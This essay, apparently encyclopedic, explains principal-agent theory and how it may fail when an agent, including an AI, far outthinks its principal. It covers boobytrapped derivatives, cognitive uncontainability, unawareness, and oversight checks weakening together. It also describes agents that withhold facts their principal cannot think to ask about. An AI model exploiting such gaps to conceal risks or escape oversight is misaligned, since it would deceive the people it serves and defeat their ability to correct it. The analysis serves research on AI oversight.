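# Principal-agent problems with a far more intelligent agent, and why the principal may not know what to ask

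## What is a principal-agent problem, and what does the standard theory assume?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for her, but the agent has different aims. Examples include an owner who hires a manager and a patient who consults a doctor. The agent makes choices that affect the principal, and he usually knows things about them that she does not. Economists began to treat such relations as one general problem around 1970, and Ross (1973) gave an early formal statement of it. The resulting theory now covers executive pay, insurance and the regulation of monopolies, among other subjects.

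More recently, researchers have applied the theory to AI systems that do tasks for people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the goals a designer writes into such a system with the terms of a contract that leaves things out. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, consider paying an AI marketing agent by the profit or audience it brings in, rather than by the amount of text or by subscription, as providers mostly charge now. Researchers disagree about whether the theory still holds when the agent is far more intelligent than the principal, partly because the principal may not have thought of the relevant possibilities at all. Judging this requires knowing how much economists normally assume the principal knows.

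Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, argue that the problem arises when the parties want different things and the agent has information that the principal lacks. It disappears if either condition is missing. If an owner could see everything her manager saw and did, she could write a contract that paid him only for doing what she would have done herself. If the manager shared her aims, the only remaining difficulty would be getting information to the right people. But the agent's private knowledge is hard to remove, because principals often hire agents for what they know. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1968 and concluded that the principal "can never hope to completely check the agent's performance".

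Arrow's *The Economics of Agency* (1984) later divided principal-agent problems into hidden action and hidden information. In problems of hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and she cannot infer it from the result because the result also depends on luck. In problems of hidden information, the agent has observed something that the principal has not, so she may see exactly what he does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. A patient can face both problems when she cannot tell how carefully her doctor studied her test results (hidden action) or whether her condition requires the operation he recommends (hidden information). Laffont and Martimort recount a case of hidden action that Adam Smith described in 1776. French farmers who owed their landlord half their produce used his cattle for carting instead of farm work, and kept all the earnings from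 the carting.

The principal's main tool is a contract, meaning any rule she fixes in advance that ties the agent's reward or his permitted actions to something observable. In the usual model, she offers the contract and he accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he chooses an action, a result follows, and she pays what the contract prescribes for that result. Her offer must meet two conditions. Under the participation constraint, the agent must expect at least as much from the job as he could get elsewhere. Under the incentive constraint, the action she wants must also be the best one for him, given the contract.

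### A worked example

Suppose a project pays the owner 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It succeeds with probability 0.4 if the manager makes no effort and 0.8 if he does. He would want 10 in money to make up for the effort. He has no other offer worth anything, both parties care only about average earnings, and his pay cannot fall below zero, which economists call limited liability.

If the owner could observe effort, she would pay 10 for it and nothing otherwise. The project would bring in 80 on average and she would keep 70. With no effort and no pay she would keep 40.

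In fact she sees only success or failure, so his pay has to depend on that. Let b be the bonus for success. Working gives the manager 0.8b − 10 and idling gives him 0.4b, so he works only if

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 25.

At exactly 25 he is indifferent, and by convention he then does as she wishes; any larger bonus would make him prefer to make the effort. Paying him for failure as well would not help, because his choice depends only on the difference between the two payments. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, proves more generally that, under some regularity conditions, the smallest sufficient bonus is the extra cost of the effort divided by the extra probability of the best result, here 10 / (0.8 − 0.4) = 25. With this bonus, the manager's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, and the owner keeps 80 − 20 = 60.

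So he receives 20 for an effort that cost him 10. The other 10 is his agency rent, which is what he gains beyond the minimum needed to make him take the job. He could accept the contract, do nothing, and still expect 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the owner has to let him gain at least that much from working. The rent does not come from bargaining power, because she makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

The rent grows as results become poorer evidence of effort. If an idle manager succeeded with probability 0.6, the bonus would have to be 50 and his rent would be 30. The owner would keep 40 if he worked and 60 if he idled, so she would let him idle, even though his effort would add 20 to revenue and cost him 10.

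Limited liability matters just as much. If the owner could fine the manager, she could pay him 15 for success and charge him 10 for failure. The gap is still 25, so he works, but his expected pay drops to 10 and she keeps the full 70. Carroll describes a more drastic version, "selling the firm to the agent", in which the manager pays her 70 in advance and keeps whatever the project brings. In practice, agents may lack the money, or the law may forbid such large penalties. Most people also dislike large risks and want extra pay to bear them. Arrow observes that the president of a large corporation can hardly answer personally for the swings in its income.

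Hidden information produces rents in a different way. In Arrow's example, the principal is a monopoly and the agents are its customers, some keen and some lukewarm, whom it cannot tell apart. If it offers a large package and a small one, each at the highest price the intended group would pay, the keen customers will buy the small one, because it is priced below what they would pay for it. To prevent this, the monopoly has to lower the price of the large package until they no longer gain by switching. It also benefits from making the small package slightly worse than it would if it could tell the customers apart, because this loses little revenue from lukewarm customers and makes switching less attractive to keen ones. As with the idle manager, the principal gives up something of value to pay less rent.

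### Delegation without payment

Sometimes the principal cannot use money to influence the agent. A competition authority, for example, decides which mergers to allow rather than paying firms to propose good ones. Holmström analysed such cases in *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal picks a delegation set, the list of actions from which the agent may choose. The agent, who knows the circumstances, then takes the permitted action that suits him best. A longer list lets the agent use more of his knowledge, but also gives him more room to act on his bias.

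A simple example shows the trade-off between using a manager's knowledge and limiting his bias. Suppose the right budget for a department is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, only the manager learns the right figure, and he always wants 10 more than that. The owner's loss is the square of the error. If she fixes the budget at 50, she ignores his knowledge, and her average loss is about 833. If she lets him choose freely, he overspends by 10 every time, and her loss is 100. The best ceiling is 90, which reduces her average loss to about 87. It has no effect when the right figure is below 80, but above 80 it keeps his choice closer to that figure. The owner can work out this ceiling without knowing the right budget, but she has to know the range of possible budgets and the size of his bias.

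### What the models take for granted

The owner in these examples knows almost everything relevant. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) states the convention that both parties know the costs, rewards and probabilities, and both observe the outcome, but only the agent knows which action he took. Carroll acknowledges that such models are toys for developing concepts, and that in practice one can rarely describe a situation well enough to calculate the best contract. The concepts still rest on five assumptions, and later sections return to each.

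1. The principal knows every action the agent could take. Without this, he may respond to her contract with something she never allowed for. Carroll imagines a contract that pays only for the very best result, and an agent who turns out to have a slightly cheaper gamble that reaches this result as often as honest work does but otherwise produces nothing. He takes the gamble, and she loses all the middling results she was counting on. Economists can relax this assumption to a degree. If she knows only some of his actions, Carroll shows, paying him a fixed share of output gives her the best guarantee against the unknown ones, because he then cannot do well unless output is high. She must still be able to measure the output.

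2. She knows every relevant state of the world and its probability. Without this, she sets the wrong terms, and a small mistake can be expensive. If an idle manager in fact succeeds with probability 0.41 and not 0.4, a bonus of 25 no longer makes him work, and the owner's expected income falls from 60 to just under 31. Dütting and colleagues name this sensitivity to small errors as a general defect of optimal contracts. If she has left out a state altogether, such as a change in the law that makes success worthless, the contract has no term for it. The agent's beliefs matter too. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) deals with parties who hold different models of the world, and there the pay has to make the desired action best according to the agent's model, whatever the principal thinks of it.

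3. She can compute the best contract. Without this, she settles for a cruder one, or for one whose effects she has misjudged. Arrow notes that in the standard model the principal can in effect predict what the agent will do under any pay schedule, which means that she can solve his problem as well as her own. With a short list of actions this is easy: for each action she finds the cheapest payments that would induce it, and then she picks the action that leaves her most. But an agent who can combine 30 separate actions has over a billion combinations to choose from. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), the best contract is still quick to compute if the actions substitute for one another in a sufficiently regular way. If all she can rely on is that each further action adds less the more he is already doing, the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows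 a method that stays fast as the number of actions grows.

4. She recognises a good outcome when she sees one. Without this, she pays for the appearance of success. If the manager can dress up a failure as a success at a cost of 2, he does best to make no effort and collect his 25 every time, and the owner is left with 15 on average, less than if she had offered no bonus. Real principals often lack a clean measure of success. Arrow points out that doctors' fees in practice do not depend on how the patient fares, and that professors judge students on criteria that nobody could have stated in advance. Such judgements are only as good as the judge.

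5. Someone enforces the contract. Without this, the owner can withhold the bonus after a success, the manager can make off with the 100, and neither has reason to believe the other's promises. Laffont and Martimort assume a benevolent court that imposes penalties on whoever breaks the terms. They warn that the assumption only looks innocuous: nobody in the model ever pays a penalty, but the threat of one keeps both sides to the agreement. Between people, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add, social sanctions or the loss of a valuable relationship can do some of a court's work. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that enforcement, or for that matter incentives and monitoring, will be effective with AI agents whose decisions people cannot interpret and which act at unprecedented speed and scale.

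## What changes when the agent thinks better, rather than only knowing more?

In the standard theory, the agent's advantage is knowing facts the principal does not. A manager knows how hard he worked or what the right budget is. The owner does not, but she could ask and would understand the answer. A more intelligent agent may also see consequences the principal cannot work out, or rely on distinctions she does not have.

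An investor who hands her savings to a fund manager can face three kinds of gap. Suppose he knows that a company in the fund is about to lose its largest customer. This is an informational gap, because she lacks the fact but could ask about it. Or suppose they have both read the whole prospectus, and only he can see from it that the fund will pay far less than it seems to promise. This is a computational gap, because she has the facts but cannot work out what follows from them. Or suppose the fund's returns depend on exchange rates, and it has never occurred to her that exchange rates change. This is a conceptual gap. She cannot ask about the risk, and if the prospectus leaves it out, she will not notice the omission.

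### Missing facts

Missing facts can do great damage even when everyone is equally clever. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, retell George Akerlof's used-car example. A car is worth $1,000 if it works and nothing if it is a "lemon", and one car in five is a lemon. Buyers who cannot tell the difference will pay at most $800. Owners of working cars refuse that price, so only lemons remain, and nobody buys. Sellers can often fix this by showing service records or offering a warranty. Similarly, a bank that sells a pool of loans can keep the riskiest slice, which signals that it believes the rest are sound.

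The same article describes a financial product called Abacus. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had filled Abacus with particularly bad mortgages, working with an investor who was betting against mortgages. Two banks that knew nothing of this bought parts of Abacus and lost almost $1 billion within months. They didn't know who had picked the mortgages, but they could have asked.

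### Facts without the means to use them

Multiplying 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977 is easy, but finding those two factors from 39,888,977 is much harder. If the number has a thousand digits, no known method can find its factors on an ordinary computer in any plausible time. So anyone who can multiply can write a contract whose value only they can estimate. For example, the contract could pay only if next January's unemployment rate matches the last digit of a factor of some enormous number.

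Nobody trades contracts like that, but a longer version of the paper (2012) derives a similar effect for products much closer to real ones. The seller is a bank with many loans, which it has sorted into classes by traits such as region and credit score. In a good class, each loan has a 50% chance of defaulting. In a lemon class, every loan defaults. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons. It pools the loans into many products, each of which pays a fixed sum unless too many of its loans default. The buyer relies on the bank to pool the loans fairly, and she can see which loans go into which product.

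Suppose there are 4,000 classes of 25 loans each, and a loan pays $1,000 if it does not default. The bank makes 1,000 products of 100 loans, each of which pays $35,000 unless more than 65 of its loans default. Without lemons, about 50 of the loans in a product default, and the chance of more than 65 is roughly one in a thousand. Now suppose 160 of the classes are lemons. If the bank pools at random, each product gets about four bad loans, and about three products fail instead of one. The lemons cut the loans' income by $2 million, but the buyers lose only about $80,000 of this. The bank absorbs the rest, because it keeps whatever the loans bring in beyond what it owes on the products.

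The bank can do better by using its secret to put 40 bad loans into each of 100 products and none into the others. Each rigged product then has an 88% chance of failing, and the buyers lose about $3.1 million. That is more than the bad loans would have earned had they been good, because a failed product pays buyers nothing even though about 30 of its loans still pay, and the bank keeps that money. Arora and colleagues call the rigged products a "boobytrap".

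A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect this by checking whether any group of 160 classes turns up suspiciously often in some set of products. Random pooling almost never produces such a pattern, so she would refuse any portfolio that had one, even without knowing which classes were lemons. A real buyer can't run this check, because there are about 10<sup>290</sup> groups.

In this small example, she could find the rigged products by using a spreadsheet to count the classes each pair of products has in common. Two honest products share two or three classes, and two rigged ones share about eleven. The bank would therefore have to rig far fewer products to stay hidden. The theorem concerns much larger portfolios, where the bank can keep such overlaps within the range of random variation and still cost the buyers more than the lemons themselves would.

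Whether a cleverer shortcut exists depends on a problem about graphs. Each class and each product is a point, and a line connects a product to a class if the product contains a loan from that class. Random pooling gives a random graph. A boobytrap is a dense subgraph, a set of classes and a set of products with more lines between them than chance would produce. Arora and colleagues assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish a random graph from one with a planted dense subgraph. A polynomial-time algorithm's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size.

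Nobody has proved this assumption. When the paper first circulated, Mike Trick objected that computers can often solve NP-hard problems in practice. *Dense-Subset Break-the-Bank Challenge*, a blog post from the time, replied that the assumption concerns typical graphs, whereas NP-hardness describes worst cases. The assumption is therefore stronger than P ≠ NP. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that any better algorithm would reduce the losses they derive.

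The closest well-studied problem is finding a planted clique, a hidden group of points that are all joined to one another. In a random graph with a million points, exhaustive search could in principle find a hidden clique of slightly more than 40 points, but the known polynomial-time methods need one on the order of 1,000, the square root of a million. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) makes these methods faster and extends them to somewhat smaller cliques, but after decades of effort the size they need still grows as the square root of the number of points.

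One common argument for such barriers has become weaker. Researchers often check whether low-degree polynomials, a broad family of simple statistics, can detect a hidden pattern, and if they can't, researchers take that as a sign that no fast method can. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproves the general form of this conjecture by constructing graphs with a hidden pattern that a fast algebraic test detects but none of these statistics do. The test does not find planted dense subgraphs, so the assumption behind the derivatives result is not refuted, but it has somewhat less support.

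A buyer who knows that she cannot check the pooling can avoid being cheated by assuming the worst and paying less, but honest sellers then bear the cost. In one illustration by Arora and colleagues, a seller with an average number of lemons loses about 6.2% of the portfolio's lemon-free value by selling the loans directly. Selling derivatives instead reduces the loss to 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power, but raises it to 8.5% if their computing power is limited. A seller who sells nothing loses 9%.

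The size of the effect depends on the product. In the more usual design, payments fall gradually as defaults mount. Rigging still increases buyers' losses, but not beyond what they would lose by buying the loans directly. Arora and colleagues also describe products that a seller cannot rig in their simple setting. Their model does not show that any bank rigged its products before the 2008 crash. Evidence of rigging would be hard to find, because in some versions of the model buyers cannot prove tampering even after they have lost their money.

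The bank in this model is no more intelligent than the buyer. It doesn't have to solve the hard problem of finding the boobytrap, because it planted the boobytrap itself. But the model still separates thinking from knowing, since a buyer who detects the boobytrap has the same data as one who misses it. So when Laffont and Martimort argue that the principal-agent problem disappears once the principal has the agent's information, they assume that she can also work out what that information implies.

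### Predicting the result but not the moves

Chess is a purer case of a computational gap, because both players see the whole board and know all the rules. According to *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in any domain too complicated for perfect play. The principle is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who ran into this difficulty when he tried to write about a superhumanly intelligent character. Someone who could always predict the next move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it does by making those moves herself. A weaker player cannot predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but she can still be confident that it will beat her.

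In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how someone can predict the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. A passenger may be unable to guess any of the turns a friend will take through the city and still be sure of reaching the airport. Similarly, a weak chess player would guess the same next move for Garry Kasparov as for an ordinary grandmaster, and her belief that Kasparov is stronger would affect only whom she expects to win.

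For a principal, this is reassuring only if she knows what the agent is trying to achieve. The passenger expects to reach the airport because her friend wants to take her there. An investor who knows that her manager is brilliant and lives on commission should expect him to earn a lot of commission, but not necessarily to earn her a good return. This also undermines a step in the standard model, where the principal sets the bonus by working out how the agent will respond. If he is much better at the task than she is, she cannot calculate his response, even though she can expect it to suit him.

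Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes the broader problem that a person may be unable to hold all of an agent's possible strategies in her mind. Such an agent is cognitively uncontainable relative to her. Whether an agent is uncontainable also depends on the domain. A novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but she can be sure that it will not knock the board over. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player is containable, because people can play perfectly too. An agent does not have to be more intelligent than people to be uncontainable, since a less capable program can surprise them by searching where they seldom look.

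In the strong form, the agent uses facts the principal does not know, and she would not recognise its plan as good even if she saw it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants a cooler house. That person could understand a proposal to run river water past the walls, but the sketch would mean nothing to him because he does not know the physics that makes the machine work.

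### Contracts the principal cannot write

The eleventh-century householder knows he wants a cooler house, but a conceptual gap can also keep the principal from stating what she wants. Piermont's *Iterated Revelation* (2024) gives an example with an investor and a broker. The exchange rate will be favourable or unfavourable with equal probability, and there are three assets, here called A, B and C.

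| | Investor, favourable rate | Investor, unfavourable rate | Broker, either rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asset B | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Asset C | 2 | 0 | 4 |

If it does not occur to the investor that exchange rates can vary, she cannot write "A if the rate is favourable, B otherwise" and must choose one asset for all circumstances. On average, A earns her 2, B earns 3 and C earns 1, so she picks B, and the broker gets 2. He does not explain exchange rates to her, because she would then write the conditional contract, which would raise her average earnings to 5 but reduce his income to 1.

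The investor's experience may never show her that she is missing something. She is right about what each asset earns on average, and she has chosen the best one. Her returns vary between 0 and 6, but she can attribute that to luck. Economists have formal models of this kind of unawareness. It differs from uncertainty because an uncertain investor would assign a probability to a change in the rate. Piermont's model is broader and covers any reason why someone cannot express a contract, including legal and technical limits. It therefore also applies to a principal who understands a distinction but cannot use it in a contract.

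### Which remedies survive

An informational gap leaves the five standard assumptions intact. The other gaps break some of them, and the usual remedies suffer accordingly.

| | Informational gap | Computational gap | Conceptual gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions that fail | None | She can compute the best contract; often also that she recognises a good outcome | She knows every action and every state; often also that she recognises a good outcome |
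| Audits | Work if the auditor can observe the fact | Work only if the auditor can do the reasoning | Work only if the auditor has the concept |
| Bonuses for results | Work, but leave the agent a rent | Work if she can measure the result | Reward only what her measure happens to capture |
| Reporting duties | Work if someone can verify the reports | Add data that she cannot use | Miss whatever she cannot specify |

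Audits mainly give the principal more information. In the derivatives model, every transaction is already public, yet a regulator faces the same impossible search as the buyers. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) makes the related argument that a principal who could observe an AI agent's internal states still could not reliably infer what it intended. A principal could hire a cleverer auditor, but she would then have to manage a second agent.

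Reporting duties help least when the agent has concepts that the principal lacks. The investor could demand that her broker disclose "all material risks", but she would not notice if he left out a risk she had no concept of. Piermont points out that someone who can express more can always act like someone who can express less, and nobody can prove that he is pretending.

Bonuses hold up better, because judging a result is often easier than producing it. Tallinn and Ngo's *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* mentions a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from people's evaluations of its attempts, although people could not easily have demonstrated the movement. For some computational problems, techniques such as interactive proofs let a weak checker verify an answer she could never have found. A bonus can also cover a risk the principal has never heard of, if the risk affects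 what she measures. For example, an investor who bases the bonus on returns in her own currency automatically accounts for exchange-rate losses.

But the price may be too high. If Piermont's investor paid her broker a fixed share of her earnings on top of his commission, he would gain from explaining exchange rates only if the share exceeded one half. She would then keep less than 2.5, although she already earns 3 without his help. A more finely tuned bonus could do better, but to design it she would have to know what she was paying him to reveal. A principal's measure of success may also leave out something important. The householder could pay for a cool house and get one, but have no term in the contract covering a leak of poisonous refrigerant.

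### Do people not already manage experts cleverer than themselves?

People often delegate to those more intelligent than themselves. Patients rely on surgeons and legislatures on central banks, usually without disaster. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that delegation to institutions such as central banks and courts works because the principal can monitor the agent, assess its performance and revoke its powers. She can do this without being as clever as the agent, as long as she or someone working for her can recognise failure. Members of a legislature may not know how to set interest rates, but they can read the inflation figures and hire economists with much the same training as the central bank's.

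A large difference in ability does not necessarily make delegation hopeless. Much of the difference between a human expert and a far more intelligent agent is one of degree, in that the agent knows more facts and sees further ahead. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that such a lead must leave the principal much worse off. Some of the agent's advantages are also limited. AI Impacts, a research group, calculates that nobody can predict a pinball's path for more than about 12 bounces, because by then an atom-sized uncertainty about the ball's starting position has grown as large as the disks the ball bounces off. And if the planted dense subgraph assumption is true, a superintelligent adviser could not feasibly find another bank's boobytrap in a large portfolio either.

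Rost nevertheless argues that a large enough lead changes how oversight works. In human institutions, accountability, the power to correct mistakes and the right to contest decisions are separate checks, so one can catch what another misses. But all three depend on people being able to understand and judge what the agent does, and they weaken together if the agent exceeds that ability. This is a serious objection to relying on the record of human experts, which comes from cases where the checks were still partly independent. Rost's argument does not establish how large a lead would be enough, or that any agent will have one.

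Another possible difference in kind is that the principal may be unable to learn the agent's concepts. When the agent is human, she normally can. The investor would grasp exchange-rate risk in an afternoon once somebody mentioned it, and an eleventh-century householder could in time learn why an air conditioner works. *Strong uncontainability* raises the possibility that people facing a superintelligent machine would be more like a chimpanzee facing an air conditioner, unable to understand it even after seeing it run. *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022) also asks whether there are ideas that humans could never understand. People can use writing and computers to follow reasoning far too long to hold in their heads, although someone can check every step of an argument and still not understand it. Nobody has produced a clear example of an idea that people could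 never learn, and it is hard to see how anyone could recognise one. If such ideas exist, experience with human experts is no guide to managing an agent that uses them. If they do not, the principal could learn whatever she is missing, but the agent may have good reasons not to teach her.

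## Why might the principal not know what to ask?

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby at a hospital in Lanarkshire, Scotland. She had diabetes, and diabetic women tend to have large babies with broad shoulders, which can get stuck after the head comes out. Doctors call this emergency shoulder dystocia, and the risk for diabetic mothers was 9–10%. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her that the baby was larger than usual but did not mention this risk. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was delivered 12 minutes after his head appeared. He suffered nerve damage to one arm and cerebral palsy from lack of oxygen, and a planned caesarean would have prevented both.

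Montgomery sued, and the case reached the UK Supreme Court as *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Montgomery had told McLellan more than once that she feared the baby was too big for a vaginal birth. McLellan testified that Montgomery had not asked "specifically about exact risks", and that if she had, McLellan would have explained shoulder dystocia. McLellan did not raise it herself because she thought serious injury to the baby very unlikely, and because she expected that women who heard of the risk would ask for caesareans, which she believed were not in their interest. The Scottish courts had sided with the hospital. A 1985 precedent required doctors to answer specific questions truthfully and fully, but the courts held that a general worry was not such a question.

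The Supreme Court overturned this and called the reliance on questions "a reversal of logic". The more a patient knows about her risks, the easier she finds it to ask the specific questions that oblige her doctor to answer. Patients who know least need the information most, but they can only say that they are anxious, and many are too intimidated to ask. Intelligence is little protection, as Montgomery had a degree in molecular biology and had worked for a pharmaceutical company, and her mother and sister were doctors.

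### Questions and the distinctions behind them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* describes a theory by Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof that helps to explain what such a patient lacks. On this theory, a question divides all the possibilities into groups that don't overlap, one for each complete answer. If Paul and Nina are the only possible guests, "Who is coming to dinner?" produces four groups: both, only Paul, only Nina, or neither. The theory has trouble with some questions, such as "If Ann is coming, will Bill come as well?", but rival theories also define a question by the statements that would answer it. To ask a simple question of this kind, a person therefore needs a distinction that divides the possibilities.

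Li and Schipper (2025), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, ran an experiment with a product that shows what happens when a distinction is missing. The product has a quality of 2 or 3, and it also has a feature that comes in version a or version b. The buyer can take one to four units, with these payoffs:

| Units bought | Quality 2, version a | Quality 2, version b | Quality 3, version b | Quality 3, version a |
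|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 14 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |

A fully informed buyer would buy one, two, three or four units, going through the columns from left to right. Suppose it has never occurred to her that the product has this feature, so she expects the payoffs for version b. She can ask whether the quality is 2 or 3, and the seller answers truthfully. If he says 2, she buys two units. If the product is in fact version a, she gets 8, when one unit would have given her 14. If he says 3, she buys three units, and with version a she gets 14, when four units would have given her 20. She loses 6 in both cases, even though she asked a sensible question and got an honest answer.

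More questions of the same sort would not help, because she can only separate quality 2 from quality 3, and each of these groups contains both versions. The problem remains even if she has thought of nearly everything. Ten independent yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 possible cases. A buyer who has thought of nine of the attributes can distinguish 512 groups, but each group contains two cases that may call for different decisions.

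She could instead ask how many units to buy. She would see this as another way of asking about quality, because she thinks the right number must be two or three. If the seller honestly answered "one", she would realise that she was missing something, though not what. But he earns $4 per unit sold, so he has a reason to say "four".

### Unawareness and uncertainty

The buyer's condition is another case of unawareness, which *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. An unaware buyer has not thought of everything that might be true, while a merely uncertain buyer has, even if she cannot assign probabilities to the possibilities.

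Unawareness also differs from being sure that something is false. An investor who is certain that nobody will sue a company has considered lawsuits, whereas an unaware investor has not. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor 50 years before the paper who was unaware of AIDS because she had not foreseen the disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, the question would have turned her unawareness into ordinary ignorance, because she would then have known that she did not know.

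This is hard to represent in the usual economic model of knowledge. The model starts with a list of states, each a complete description of how the world might be, and a person knows something if it is true in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues proved that such a model leaves no room for unawareness if three plausible conditions hold. For a possible lawsuit, they are:

- Someone who is unaware of the lawsuit does not know that it will happen, and does not know that she does not know this.
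- Nobody can know that she is unaware of this particular lawsuit.
- Someone who is unaware of the lawsuit is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Let S be the set of all states, K(E) the states in which she knows E, and U(E) the states in which she is unaware of E. With ¬ for "not", Schipper gives the proof in one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Suppose she is unaware of the lawsuit. She can never know that she is unaware of it, so the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is true in every state. The usual model assumes that everyone knows whatever is true in every state, so she must know this statement. But someone who is unaware of the lawsuit is also unaware of her own unawareness, so she cannot know it. The model therefore has no state in which she is unaware of the lawsuit, or of anything else.

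Dekel and colleagues also tried a weaker assumption, under which she only has to recognise obvious truths about things she is aware of. Even then, anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing. They trace the problem to using the same states to describe the world as the economist sees it and as the person sees it, when an unaware person's descriptions should leave something out. However, the proof depends on its conditions, and the usual model can still represent some other notions of awareness.

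Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, repair the model by using several lists of states, some of which cover more subjects than others. Schipper illustrates this with a firm whose shares are worth $100. A possible lawsuit would lower the price by $20, and a possible innovation would raise it by $20. The owner has thought only of the lawsuit, and a potential buyer has thought only of the innovation. The fullest list has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and innovation. Two smaller lists have two states each, one describing only the lawsuit and the other only the innovation. The smallest list has a single state that mentions neither. Each state in a fuller list is matched to the state in a smaller list that describes the same situation with one or both subjects left out.

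Whatever actually happens, the buyer reasons with the list of states that mentions only the innovation. In those states, a statement about the lawsuit is neither true nor false, because their descriptions leave the lawsuit out. This removes the contradiction, because "She does not know that she is unaware of the lawsuit" is now true only in states whose descriptions cover the lawsuit, so she no longer has to know it.

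At a price of $100, the owner is content to sell because he thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer is content to buy because she thinks it is worth $100 or $120. In the usual models, rational people do not make such purely speculative trades when their rationality is common knowledge. Here each side would want to reconsider if it knew what the other had thought of, but neither can ask. In the model, the owner can also know that the buyer has never thought of a lawsuit, so an agent can know which question the principal is unable to ask.

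### Knowing that something is missing

People often suspect that they have overlooked something. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person can know she is unaware of something, as long as she does not know what it is. In *Partial Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2018) note that the model with richer and poorer lists cannot express this suspicion, and they develop a logic that can. In their example, a buyer has heard of quantum computers but not of the property that makes them different from ordinary ones. She can still call it "whatever distinguishes a quantum computer" and reason about it to some extent.

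Halpern and Piermont show that she can sometimes even use it in a contract. Suppose she wants a machine only if it has a property that she cannot name. She is also unsure what "quantum computer" means, and considers three cases possible:

| | Has a property she knows | Has the property she wants | Is a "quantum computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Case 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Case 3 | No | No | Yes, because the term means something else |

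If she agrees to buy the machine whenever it is a quantum computer, then in case 3 she will get one she does not want. If the contract also requires the property she knows, the sale goes through only in case 1, so she gets exactly what she wants without learning what the missing property is.

To ask about a property, the principal needs a term for it, and somebody has to be able to tell whether the term applies. Halpern and Piermont prove that an efficient contract exists if both parties are aware of the same things and care only about properties and concepts they are aware of. Halpern and Piermont consider equal awareness a reasonable assumption when both parties have read the contract and nothing outside it matters. But the theorem doesn't cover an agent who knows of a relevant property that the contract does not mention.

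Montgomery was partly aware of her risk. She feared that the baby was too big to be delivered vaginally, which pointed to the danger, but only McLellan knew what it was. The lower courts found Montgomery's concern too general to require an answer. The Supreme Court said doctors must take account of patients' expressions of concern as well as their specific questions.

In Plato's *Meno*, written long before these models, Meno asks Socrates how he can look for something when he does not know at all what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. A buyer with partial awareness can partly overcome this problem by looking for "whatever distinguishes a quantum computer", but someone who has no idea that anything is missing cannot.

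Socrates replies by asking a slave boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given square. The boy suggests doubling the side, then making it one and a half times as long, and then admits he does not know. Socrates draws the diagonal and asks how large a square built on it would be. The boy counts the triangles and gets the right answer. Socrates takes this as a sign that the boy is remembering what his soul already knew. But the boy did not think of the diagonal himself. He could check that it worked only after Socrates, who already had the idea, asked him about it.

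The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, in essays from the 1960s onwards, described people who can ask a question but cannot yet conceive of its answer. A person may wonder why a kettle hums before it boils and have good reasons to reject every explanation she can think of. The right explanation, which she may never have considered, is that steam bubbles collapse in the cooler water above them. Her question does not fit neatly into the picture of questions as dividing up possibilities, since she cannot describe the group that contains the truth. Still, she is much better placed than someone who has never noticed the hum, because she knows what to ask a physicist, even if she may have trouble understanding the answer.

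### "What should I know that I have not asked?"

A principal who suspects she is missing something can ask the agent what it is. She does not need to name anything she has not thought of, but the question leaves the agent to decide what counts as an answer.

McLellan knew about shoulder dystocia but did not think it worth mentioning. According to the evidence in the case, even when the baby's shoulders stick, the risk of nerve damage to the arm is about 0.2%, and the risk of brain damage or death from lack of oxygen is below 0.1%. The Supreme Court replied that the emergency is itself frightening and dangerous for the mother. It also held that medical expertise cannot settle how much a patient should mind one risk compared with another, because that depends on her values. A doctor could therefore sincerely answer "nothing" to the general question and be wrong by her patient's standards.

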